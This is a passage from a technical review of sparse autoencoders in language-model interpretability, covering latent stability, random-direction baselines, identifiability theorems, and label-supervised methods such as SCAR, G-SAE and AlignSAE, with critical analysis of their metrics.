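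For example, suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has three latents, only one of which can be active at a time. If the decoder directions are 120 degrees apart, the average squared error is about 0.29. Turning all three by any angle leaves the error the same, so the data determine the plane and spacing of the directions but not their angle within the plane. After a turn of 60 degrees, each new direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old one, so the 0.7 rule would count all three latents as different.

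Gerasimov and colleagues tested a similar mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had their own directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different starts recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that crowding features into a plane is enough to cause instability, though the researchers acknowledge it doesn't prove that this explains every unstable latent in a real network.

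There is some evidence that stable latents match real features of the network. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents, even though automatic descriptions of those latents could still score well. But a mistake that lowers the loss will also reappear in every run. The diagonal latent in the earlier two-dimensional example, for instance, lowers the L1 penalty whatever the random start.

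### What it costs to impose a direction

In the circle example, rotating the whole dictionary puts a latent at any chosen angle without raising the loss. Real activations aren't so symmetrical, but the increase in loss from choosing one decoder direction is still limited. If we replace the least useful latent in the best possible dictionary with one that points in the chosen direction, the encoder can always keep the new latent inactive, and the loss is then the same as if the old latent had been deleted. So no choice of direction has to raise the loss by more than deleting the least useful latent would. The removal experiments on GPT-2 suggest that this increase is very small.

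The same argument applies to a direction drawn at random, so a small change in the loss doesn't show whether the network uses the chosen direction.

Korznikov and colleagues went much further and imposed random directions on every latent. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B under three restrictions. The first kept the decoder fixed at random directions. The second let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The third kept the encoder weights fixed at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. The results below are for SAEs with about 160 active latents per token that use BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens instead of a set number for each token.

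| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latents most related to a concept. Guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers replaced some of the latent values for one city with those for another. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as the language people speak there.

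They also tested how interpretable the latents were. One language model described each latent from the text that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which other passages would activate the latent. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the one whose decoder stayed near its random start scored 0.88. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That seems right, but the restricted SAEs aren't as random as they sound. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its initial direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the initial one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so each latent has plenty of room to learn. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a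 perpendicular direction, the variance explained fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

If the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active. This may explain why the SAE with a fixed decoder did fairly well at probing, which uses only the latents' values, and badly at editing, which also uses their directions. The SAE with a fixed encoder showed the opposite pattern.

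The fully trained SAEs were also better more often than the headline comparison suggests. In 30 comparisons with restricted SAEs, across several layers, models and designs, they explained significantly more variance every time, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Shi and colleagues point out that the editing scores in the other two settings were all close to 0.5, so the test could hardly distinguish trained from restricted SAEs there.

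In a more demanding test by Makelov and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, however, SAEs with a decoder fixed at random did markedly worse than trained ones. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". The test measures whether changing a small number of latents can alter the model's answer as changing the names would.

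The limit on how many latents a test may change probably matters. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. Adding up many such directions can produce almost any edit, but adding up only a few can't. Tests that allow only a few changes are therefore more informative for someone who wants one latent to control one concept.

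With artificial data, researchers can compare the directions an SAE learns with the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance but recovered very different shares of the features. TopK recovered 43%, while the other three recovered at most the 9% mentioned earlier, mostly the most common features.

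When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. The researchers warn against concluding from this that TopK is better, since restricted TopK SAEs remained competitive with trained ones on real activations.

### What would make the dictionary unique

Under some conditions, the data determine the dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) restate a classic theorem of this kind in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. It assumes that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most s decoder directions, and that every combination of s directions occurs, with weights that vary freely. It also assumes that any 2s directions are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and produce the same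 activations have the same directions, apart from order, length and sign.

The last condition ensures that there is only one way to write each activation. Suppose two different sets of latent values, z and z′, gave the same result. Then

W_dec(z − z′) = 0

If two different sets of latent values gave the same activation, their difference would give zero. Each set has at most s nonzero values, so the difference has at most 2s, and 2s or fewer directions would be linearly dependent. The theorem's condition rules this out. In the earlier example, the activation (1, 1) had two descriptions because the dictionary contained both axes and the diagonal. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the condition fails there as soon as two latents can be active together. Proving that the dictionary itself is unique takes a longer argument.

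Ordinary SAEs don't meet these conditions. They leave part of the activation unexplained, and nothing in their training keeps every set of 2s directions independent. Squires and Ravikumar note that without the independence restriction, the usual SAE model doesn't have the theorem's guarantee. Checking for independence after training is impractical for a large dictionary because there are too many sets of directions to test.

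Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a more forgiving version. It allows a small reconstruction error and considers only combinations of latents that actually occur. If two SAEs satisfy its conditions, they must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same latent values. The conditions are roughly these:

- The reconstruction error is low for almost every activation.
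- The directions active in any two activations, taken together, are close to perpendicular.
- Latents occur in varied combinations and with varied values.
- The encoder can compute the right latent values from the activation.

The theorem's requirement of varied combinations means that, for every latent, some pairs of activations must share that latent and no other. A dictionary with clean latents for both dogs and labradors can't satisfy this, because any two activations that share the labrador latent also share the dog latent. Absorption also affects pairs of latents like these, where one represents a subtype of the other. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about many of the dictionaries that people would most like to have.

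Practical SAEs also have imperfect encoders. Finding the best few latents for an activation is a hard search problem, and an SAE approximates the solution with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Two SAEs with similar dictionaries can therefore use them differently. Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents.

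Across separate runs of TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, with 4,096 latents and k = 40, the decoder directions of matched latents had an average cosine of 0.81. But the number of latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in either, was only 0.40, which means about 23 of the 40 active latents were the same. For monitoring, this disagreement over which latents are active matters more than the angle between directions, because a monitor depends on when a latent is active.

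Allowing latents to take negative values raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 of the 40, although the reconstruction became slightly worse. This change removes the need for separate latents that point in opposite directions. The researchers then added a penalty that pushes latents that are active together to be perpendicular, and an encoder that refines its answer in several steps. On artificial data, these SAEs were almost identical from run to run. On Pythia, they had the lowest reconstruction error of all, but the overlap fell to 0.38, below that of ordinary TopK. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining problem is that training doesn't reliably find the best solution.

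### Choosing the starting point

If the random start affects which dictionary training reaches, a person can try to influence the result by choosing the start. This can also help control which latent learns a given concept, which choosing the training text can't do. For example, if only latent 17 starts out pointing at a concept, it has an advantage over the other latents in learning it.

An SAE's random initialization can have lasting effects. Korznikov and colleagues tracked an SAE that explained 86% of the variance by the end of training. It already explained 80% after 5% of the training steps, when most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. After 10% of the steps, their cosines with their initial values were still about 0.8. Much of the early improvement therefore came from learning to use directions that were close to their random initial values.

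A shared random seed can affect comparisons between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope used the same seed. They suspect this helps explain why another team could match latents between neighbouring layers.

Instead of initializing the latents at random, we can initialize them with activations sampled from the data. On small artificial problems this can shorten training, because the latents start in parts of the space where the data lie. But an activation is usually a mixture of several features, and a random sample contains mostly common ones. If we initialize 16,384 latents from 16,384 random tokens, the chance that any token contains a concept with a frequency of one in a million is about 1.6%, so sampling can help with such a rare concept only if someone first finds text that contains it.

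A stricter approach ties the decoder directions to the data throughout training. Nelson and colleagues cite work by Fel and colleagues, who required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations and found that dictionaries became more consistent. This restricts the whole dictionary but doesn't ensure that it includes any particular concept.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each direction reappeared across runs. They then started new SAEs from the 16,384 most reproducible directions and trained them briefly. These SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones and had more stable latents. SAEs that started from the least reproducible directions still did much worse after the same training.

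This is good evidence that an initialization can survive a short period of training, though some of the reproducible directions drifted towards less reproducible ones. The experiment selected directions by how often they reappeared, regardless of what they represented. Someone choosing a concept would instead take a direction from a probe, or from a steering experiment in which adding the direction changed the network's output as intended.

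In the circle example, suppose we want a latent at 0 degrees, so we start one there and the others at 100 and 240 degrees. Training will space the three evenly. The loss depends only on the angles between them, so gradient descent on the angles leaves their average unchanged, and they finish at about −7, 113 and 233 degrees. Our latent has moved only about 7 degrees, because no angle fits the data better than another. If the activations instead lay along a few distinct directions, training would pull the latent towards one of those, and its starting point would mainly affect which one it reached.

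However, a latent that stays near its starting direction hasn't necessarily learned the concept. If we had started it at 60 degrees, the final loss on the circle would have been the same. Similarly, an SAE could start a latent from a toxicity probe that follows hostile intent or from one that mostly follows swear words, and reconstruct the activations almost equally well either way. The starting direction also doesn't determine when the latent will be active, since the encoder keeps changing and the loss doesn't require the latent to respond to every toxic sentence.

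## Training chosen latents with labels from the start

If the loss includes a term that compares a latent's value with a label, the label can influence the latent at every training step, whereas a starting direction influences it mainly early in training. *SCAR* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) used such a term for one latent of a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta. Every token received its prompt's label, such as 1 for toxic or 0 for not toxic. The term pushed the latent's value up on tokens labelled 1 and down on tokens labelled 0.

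To test the result, they trained decision trees, which classify examples by a series of threshold tests, to recognise the concept from the latents. The trees needed up to 98% fewer nodes when the SAE had a supervised latent, one assigned to a named concept and trained with labels. Steering with that latent made the model's output about 15% less toxic on average, and up to 30% less. Steering with an SAE trained without labels garbled the text.

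*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, extends the method to several concepts with a guided SAE, or G-SAE. It also introduces a score for how well a single latent captures a concept.

### One token through a guided SAE

The main G-SAEs read the residual stream of Llama 3 8B after its 3rd or 11th layer. They have 24,576 latents, six times the stream's 4,096 dimensions, and keep the 2,048 largest. That is a weak form of sparsity, since the TopK SAEs on Pythia and GPT-2 discussed earlier kept only 40 and 64. The decoder is the usual one, but the encoder's output, h = W_enc x + b_enc, passes through an extra function after TopK:

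z = sigmoid(TopK(h))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so that a latent's value can be compared with a label y of 0 or 1. The loss has two parts with equal weight:

reconstruction loss = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

conditioning loss = −mean[y log z + (1 − y) log(1 − z)]

The conditioning loss averages over only the supervised latents, which come first in z. The remaining latents, called free latents, learn from reconstruction alone.

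The sentence "He is a complete idiot" is labelled toxic. The encoder turns the activation of its last token into 24,576 numbers. If the first, h₀, is 0.4, then z₀ is 0.60 and the conditioning loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51. The loss's gradient with respect to h₀ is z₀ − y = −0.40, so the next training step changes the first row of W_enc to raise h₀ on activations like this one. If h₀ later reaches 3, z₀ is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05.

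Apart from the TopK step and the influence of the reconstruction loss, a supervised latent's encoder is a linear probe trained by logistic regression.

The label term also counteracts absorption. If the toxicity latent's value drops to 0.05 on a toxic token because a narrower latent activates in its place, the conditioning loss on that token is 3.0, whereas reconstructing the activation as all zeros would give a reconstruction loss of only 1.

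The conditioning loss doesn't involve the decoder, so the latent's decoder direction is learned entirely from reconstruction. We can estimate this direction by supposing that z₀ matches the labels exactly and is the only latent. The squared error is then smallest when the decoder direction equals the average activation on toxic tokens minus the average on non-toxic ones. (Dividing by ‖x‖² gives some tokens more weight in these averages.) When there are other latents, they can represent parts of that difference instead.

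After training, detecting toxicity in a new token means reading z₀. Steering uses only the decoder direction d₀, which Härle and colleagues rescale to the length of the current activation and add to the residual stream:

x_new = x + α (‖x‖/‖d₀‖) d₀

For toxicity they set α to −0.4. If the activation x has length 10, this adds a vector of length 4 pointing away from toxicity, and the later layers use the changed activation. To reduce several concepts at once, they multiply each concept's vector by its latent's value z, so absent concepts get little correction. To increase concepts, they multiply by 1 − z instead.

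### Latents outside the top k

Read literally, the formula z = sigmoid(TopK(h)) gives all 22,528 unselected latents a value of 0.5, because TopK normally sets everything outside the k largest values to zero and sigmoid(0) is 0.5. This wouldn't harm reconstruction, since the decoder's offset could cancel these constant contributions. But a supervised latent could then go below 0.5 only if its h were negative and still among the 2,048 largest. On most non-toxic tokens, its loss would stay at log 2, about 0.69.

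Alternatively, unselected latents could output exactly zero. Zero is the right output for non-toxic tokens, but if the latent is not in the top k on a toxic token, the loss contains log 0, which is minus infinity. Capping the log keeps the loss finite, but no gradient passes through the TopK step to raise h₀. SCAR avoided both problems by applying the label term to h₀ before the selection.

Neither the G-SAE paper nor the project page for *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* specifies which version was used. The results fit the second better. In the privacy experiments, none of the supervised latents was active on words without a privacy label. Steering would also make little sense with a default of 0.5, since it would push at half strength against every kind of personal information that was absent. Anyone reimplementing the method has to decide how to handle this, and could compute the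 label term before TopK.

### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

A latent is monosemantic if it responds to one concept only. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) of Härle and colleagues also requires that no other latent carries that concept. It uses a labelled test set and three measurements:

- accs₀ is the accuracy of the best single latent, found by training a decision tree and taking the test at its root.
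- The local term is 2(accs₀ − accs₁), where accs₁ is the accuracy of the best latent left after removing the first. It reaches 1 if the best latent is perfect and all the others can only guess.
- The global term is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy, over accs₀, as the tree grows and uses more latents.

The score is then

FMS = accs₀ × (local + global) / 2

Härle and colleagues illustrate it with an SAE for Llama 3 8B that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had trained without labels. Its best latent has an accuracy of 0.75. The local term is 0.10, so the next latent is nearly as good, at 0.70. The global term is 0.79, so larger trees are on average 0.21 more accurate, at about 0.96. The concept is therefore in the dictionary, but spread over many latents. The formula gives

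0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79) / 2 ≈ 0.33

The paper reports 0.34, which matches the average of the SAE's separate scores for toxicity (0.42), Shakespearean style (0.37) and private information (0.24). The inputs above also look like averages.

A low FMS can mean either that a concept is spread out across latents or that the dictionary contains nothing about it. If the concept is missing, every accuracy is 0.5, the local term is 0, and the global term is 1 because extra latents don't help, so the score is 0.25 rather than zero. The global term also depends on accs₀. No tree can be more than 100% accurate, so the average gain is at most 1 − accs₀ and the global term is at least accs₀. A more accurate latent therefore raises the score both directly through accs₀ and through the global term, even if the rest of the dictionary stays the same.

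### How the guided SAE scored

Härle and colleagues trained G-SAEs on three labelled datasets. The first, RealToxicityPrompts, contains toxic and non-toxic text. The second pairs lines of Shakespeare with modern versions. The third has word-level labels for 24 kinds of personal information, such as names and telephone numbers. For comparison, they trained ordinary SAEs on the same text without the conditioning loss. The fourth column below follows from the local term.

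| Concept | SAE | Best latent | Best latent after removing it | Global term | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity | Guided | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style | Guided | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Private information | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Private information | Guided | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

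For all 26 concepts, the most informative latent was the one assigned to that concept in training, so nobody had to search for it. An ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match that single latent's accuracy, and more than 750 for usernames, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

However, the fourth column shows a good deal of leakage, which is information about a chosen concept carried by latents other than the one assigned to it. When the supervised latent is excluded, the guided SAE's best remaining latent is still about as accurate as the best one in an ordinary SAE. The conditioning loss added a good detector, but it doesn't penalise free latents for also carrying the concept. In the paper's examples, the toxicity latent was active throughout toxic prompts, while the next-best latent was active only on swear words. For Shakespeare, the third-best latent was active on words like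 "shall".

The design of the comparison also favours the guided SAE. The conditioning loss trains a latent to predict the labels, and FMS then measures how well the best latent predicts labels of the same kind. With the ordinary SAE, labels are used only to select one of 24,576 already trained latents and a threshold, while the guided SAE's training also uses them to adjust thousands of encoder weights.

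Suppose we added a separate probe with an accuracy of 0.78 to the ordinary SAE for toxicity, as an extra latent with a decoder direction of zero. The reconstruction and the other latents wouldn't change. But the local term would become 2(0.78 − 0.69) = 0.18, the global term would be at least 0.78, and the FMS would be at least 0.37, which is the guided SAE's score. The same calculation for Shakespearean style gives at least 0.57, also the guided score. So these scores aren't evidence that guided training reorganised the dictionary around the concept. Härle and colleagues shuffled the labels only when scoring, so a useful control would be to shuffle them before training.

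The ordinary SAEs were also weak baselines, because they were trained only on the small labelled datasets. EleutherAI's SAE, trained on 8.5 billion tokens of general text, scored 0.42 on toxicity, above the guided SAE's 0.37. The two differ in width and training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that an SAE can do as well on this score without labels. Adding the labels to EleutherAI's SAE after its ordinary training raised its toxicity score to about 0.50.

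A score that needs no labels would avoid some of this bias. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) proposes one for image models, based on how coherent the set of inputs that activate a latent is. A latent wouldn't score higher merely for matching the training labels, but the score also couldn't show whether the latent matched the requested concept.

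### What the labels cost the rest of the dictionary

Härle and colleagues conclude from SAE-Bench, a standard set of tests, that guided SAEs match ordinary ones in general ability, but the individual results are more mixed. When reconstructions replaced the network's activations, guided SAEs preserved its predictions about as well as ordinary ones on the toxicity data and better on the other two datasets. However, their squared error was higher, at 0.41 compared with 0.33 for toxicity and 0.26 compared with 0.13 for private information. In earlier trials, a higher weight on the conditioning loss made the latents more interpretable and the reconstruction slightly worse.

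The absorption results are hard to interpret because the paper marks higher values as better, whereas a higher absorption fraction is usually worse. The measured fraction rose from 0.34 to 0.61 for the toxicity SAE and from 0.06 to 0.41 for the privacy SAE. If these are absorption fractions in the usual sense, labels may protect the supervised latents while absorption increases among the free ones.

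### Steering results

Härle and colleagues scored steering by averaging a measure of the concept and a language model's rating of the text's grammar and coherence.

| Goal | No steering | Model Arithmetic | PreADD | ICV | DiffVec | Ordinary SAE | Guided SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| More Shakespearean | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
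| Both | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Less private information | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

PreADD and Model Arithmetic combine the model's predictions under different prompts, and Model Arithmetic also uses a classifier. ICV and DiffVec add a vector computed from labelled examples. DiffVec computes its vector from differences between activations with and without the concept. This vector is close to the decoder direction that the earlier calculation gives for a supervised latent. As expected from this similarity, DiffVec comes within 0.01 of the guided SAE on toxicity and equals it when both concepts change together.

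The guided SAE has a clear lead on Shakespearean style and private information. But DiffVec used only 20 examples for style and 192 for private information, while the guided SAE trained for 100 passes over whole datasets. The table doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the extra data.

It is also hard to see from the average how large the changes are. Without steering, the reduction in privacy violations is zero by definition, so an average score of 0.41 means text quality was 0.82. If quality stayed the same, the guided SAE's 0.53 corresponds to a 24% reduction in violations. The reduction for toxicity was 91%.

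The 91% reduction in toxicity came with a 1.1% loss in grammar and spelling. The loss was similar for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and for Gemma 2 9B, but in Llama 3 70B, an 86% reduction in toxicity came with a 12% loss. The steered model's text could also be grammatical without making sense. When one prompt broke off mid-insult after the word "stupid", the model continued with "visitor". The ordinary SAE's continuations often repeated the same sentence.

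Härle and colleagues attribute the good toxicity results to adjusting the correction according to how strongly the concept is present. But they say they make this adjustment only when steering several concepts, and use a constant strength when steering one.

Some of the evaluation tools also depend on the labels used in training. The classifier used to evaluate Shakespearean style was trained on the same dataset as the SAE. Google's Perspective API, used to measure toxicity, also supplied the labels in RealToxicityPrompts. If the API wrongly labels a word as toxic, the latent can learn that mistake and the evaluation will count the mistake as a success.

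### Noisy labels and labels for whole sentences

When similar activations have conflicting labels, the conditioning loss is smallest if the latent's value equals the fraction labelled 1. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of examples, the best value is 0.9 on toxic text and 0.1 on non-toxic text. Random mistakes narrow the range of values but don't change their order, so a threshold of 0.5 still works. Systematic mistakes are worse. If annotators usually mark a dialect as toxic, the latent learns to respond to the dialect, and more labels of the same kind won't correct it.

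RealToxicityPrompts gives each prompt a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and Härle and colleagues convert the scores to two labels by splitting them at 0.5. Prompts that score 0.49 and 0.51 therefore get opposite labels.

Giving a sentence's label to each of its tokens adds another kind of noise. If a toxic sentence has ten tokens and one is a slur, nine of its ten positive labels belong to other words. Härle and colleagues expect unrelated tokens to average out over a large training set, but they average out to the fraction of tokens labelled toxic rather than to zero. For example, with equal amounts of toxic and non-toxic text, a word equally common in both would get a value of 0.5 if its activation contained no information about its context.

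In practice the activation does carry context, but only from earlier words, because a language model like Llama processes text from left to right. The words "You are such a" have the same activations whatever follows them. If 70% of the training sentences with this opening are toxic, the best value for the latent on these four words is 0.7. The latent then partly forecasts toxicity, which is useful for stopping a model before it writes an insult but less useful for finding where the network represents the insult itself.

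Sentence labels suit Shakespearean style better than toxicity, because style affects much of a sentence, and private information has labels for individual words. These differences in labeling may partly explain why toxicity has the lowest guided score of the three. Härle and colleagues instead suggest that toxicity is a complex concept that would be easier to isolate if divided into parts such as hate speech and profanity. Training on toxic text with word-level labels would help distinguish between the two explanations.

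### Several concepts at once

Most tests of this kind cover one concept at a time. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) object that such tests assume concepts are independent, which they often aren't. They propose an evaluation that controls the correlations between concepts such as sentiment, subject and tense.

Correlations in the training data can affect both a supervised latent's detector and its decoder direction. Suppose half the training texts are toxic, and swearing appears in 90% of the toxic texts and 10% of the others. If an activation shows that a text contains swearing but reveals nothing else about toxicity, the best value for the toxicity latent is 0.9, so the latent will give false alarms on friendly swearing. Even with a perfect detector, the decoder direction can still be wrong. The difference between the average toxic and non-toxic activations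 includes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the swearing direction, so steering away from toxicity would also remove swearing.

A separate latent for swearing can fix the second problem. Once that latent accounts for the swearing, the toxicity latent's decoder direction only has to account for what remains. A free latent might learn swearing by chance, but giving swearing its own labels makes a separate latent for it much more likely. The labelled data must still contain enough friendly swearing and polite hostility to distinguish swearing from toxicity.

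The privacy experiments give some evidence that supervising related concepts together helps separate them. On one username, "20jey.malov", the guided SAE's username latent was active and its email latent wasn't, while the ordinary SAE's latents for the two were either both active or both inactive. The guided SAE didn't fully separate first names from last names, as the latent for each was weakly active on the other.

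Srivastava, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended SCAR in a similar way in *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse “Conditioned” Autoencoders*. Their M-SCAR is a single SAE on Llama 3 8B with supervised latents for toxicity, Shakespearean style and six emotions. They report areas under the ROC curve above 0.90 for toxicity and style, which means that the latent's value is higher for a random example with the concept than for a random example without it more than 90% of the time. Detection was about as good as with a separate SCAR for each concept.

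They also made the model's output more Shakespearean and less toxic at the same time, though the evidence for this comes from reading sample texts. In another test, jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, raised the toxicity score of the model's output from 0.30 to 0.85 without steering, but only to 0.45 with it. A low toxicity score doesn't show that the model refused, since instructions for something dangerous can be polite. Srivastava and colleagues leave open how many concepts one SAE can hold, and how similar they can be, before the latents interfere with one another.

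### Labels from the network's own decisions

The network may classify a text differently from its human label. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's own predictions as labels instead. If the model mistakes a sports story for business news, the label is business. The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned to sort news articles by subject or film reviews by sentiment.

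ClassifSAE reads one activation per text, taken at the token just before the model gives its answer. That activation carries information from the whole text, so the label doesn't have to be copied onto every word. The SAE trains together with a small classifier, which is trained to reproduce the model's answer from a chosen group of latents. The classifier's errors also update the SAE's weights, which tends to move the information that matters for the answer into that group. A further penalty applies to any latent active on more than 10% of the texts in a batch.

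The labels therefore influence which group of latents holds the relevant information, but they don't assign a meaning to any single latent in advance. Twenty latents together represent four news categories, and people interpret the individual latents after training, as with an ordinary SAE.

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with an ordinary TopK SAE and with two other ways of finding directions in activations, independent component analysis (ICA) and ConceptSHAP. Each method had to produce 20 concepts. These are the results for the largest model on news articles:

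| Method | Predictions unchanged after reconstruction | Predictions changed by removing one active concept | Similarity of texts sharing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0.06 |
| ConceptSHAP | 95.5% | 12.2% | 0.10 |
| TopK SAE | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.12 |
| ClassifSAE | 97.5% | 33.2% | 0.13 |

The third column is stronger evidence than a label-based score because it measures changes in the model's own answers. Removing a ClassifSAE latent changed the answer in a third of the cases where the latent was active, so the model's later layers respond to these directions. ClassifSAE's advantage over the TopK SAE was much smaller in the 70-million-parameter model, where removing a latent changed 9.9% of answers for ClassifSAE and 8.1% for the TopK SAE.

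A latent can have a large effect without being a good explanation. Removing a latent that simply meant "this is sports news" would change many answers, but that latent would add nothing to the label. The last column is meant to check for meaning, using a separate language model to measure how similar the texts that activate the same latent are. By that measure, the gain over the ordinary SAE is small. Filus and Pokuciński warn that such scores also depend on how the separate model arranges its own representations.

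## Adding chosen concepts to a dictionary that is already trained

A guided SAE learns its supervised and free latents together. Researchers can also train in stages, for example by starting with an ordinary SAE and adding latents for the concepts it lacks. Adding latents is worth the trouble only if ordinary SAEs lack many of the concepts people want.

### How many concepts are missing

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) counted the concepts missing from an image SAE with 65,536 latents. They trained the SAE on activations that CLIP produced for ImageNet photographs. CLIP is an OpenAI network that places images and text in the same space, so that a picture lies near its description.

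They named the latents with CLIP-Dissect. For each concept on a list, CLIP scores how well the concept's name fits each image in a large set. CLIP-Dissect compares these scores with a latent's values on the same images and gives the latent the name of the concept whose scores match best. A concept counts as covered if at least one latent has its name.

| List of concepts | Length | Covered | Share |
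|---|---|---|---|
| Broden (objects and simple visual attributes) | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96.3% |
| Common English words, short list | 3,000 | 1,857 | 61.9% |
| VLG-CBM (related to ImageNet) | 4,729 | 3,445 | 72.8% |
| DECIDER (related to ImageNet) | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55.3% |
| Common English words, long list | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28.0% |

These percentages are a rough guide at best. Each latent gets only one name, so if "sofa" always fits slightly better than "couch", then "couch" counts as missing. Many common English words also describe nothing visible. On the other hand, the method as described names every latent, however poor the match. Even 65,536 names drawn at random would include about 96% of the 20,000 words.

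Still, someone with a particular word in mind will often find no latent whose best description is that word. The SAE had no such latent for 27% to 45% of the concepts on the two ImageNet lists, even though it was trained on ImageNet images.

### Assigning latents to relations

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a way of adding concepts in a small, controlled setting. They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to memorise the biographies and answer questions about them. Then they froze the model and trained an SAE on its activation at the last token of each question, just before the answer. The SAE had 10,000 free latents and six supervised latents, one for each of these attributes.

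Training has two phases. For the first 100 passes over the data, the SAE learns without labels. The labels come in during the second phase, which lasts 500 passes and uses this loss:

loss = reconstruction + 0.001 · sparsity + binding + 0.01 · decorrelation + 0.5 · value

The binding term makes the correct supervised latent the largest of the six. A softmax function turns their values into shares that sum to 1:

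share of relation r = exp(z_r) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₆))

The binding loss is minus the log of the correct relation's share. If a question is about an employer and all six latents are equal, the share is 1/6 and the loss is 1.79. If the employer latent rises to 3 while the others stay at 0, the share is 0.80 and the loss is 0.22.

Unlike G-SAE's loss, which compares each latent with its own label, this loss depends only on the differences between latents. Adding 10 to all six would leave the loss unchanged, so the employer latent needn't be zero on a question about a birthday. To use these latents as detectors, one has to compare them with each other. The loss also assumes that every input involves exactly one of the six relations, which is true of these questions but not of ordinary text.

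The mutual information gap shows how much this matters. It takes the information that the best supervised latent gives about a relation, subtracts what the next-best latent gives, and divides by the total information needed to identify the relation. With six equally common relations, the gap would be about 0.93 if each latent were active only for its own relation, but Yang and colleagues measured 0.17. The abstract describes the improvement as infinite because an ordinary SAE scored 0.000.

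The value term is meant to make each supervised latent useful for predicting the answer. A small network predicts the answer's first token from a single number, the value of the correct latent. At the end of training, its loss was about 3.4, roughly the same as guessing uniformly among 30 tokens. The latents therefore seem to represent which relation a question asks about but carry little information about the answer itself.

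At layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2, the correct latent was the largest on every training question and on 91% of questions with new wording, such as "alma mater" instead of "go to college". At layer 0, it was the largest on only 24% of questions even with familiar wording, compared with 17% for guessing. This is probably because every question ends in a question mark, and early in the network the activation for that token contains little about the preceding words.

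The unlabelled first phase matters little for binding and mainly improves the rest of the dictionary. An SAE that skipped it still had the correct latent on top 97% of the time, but its sparsity loss was about 13 times higher and its free latents were much more correlated with one another.

### Swapping one answer for another

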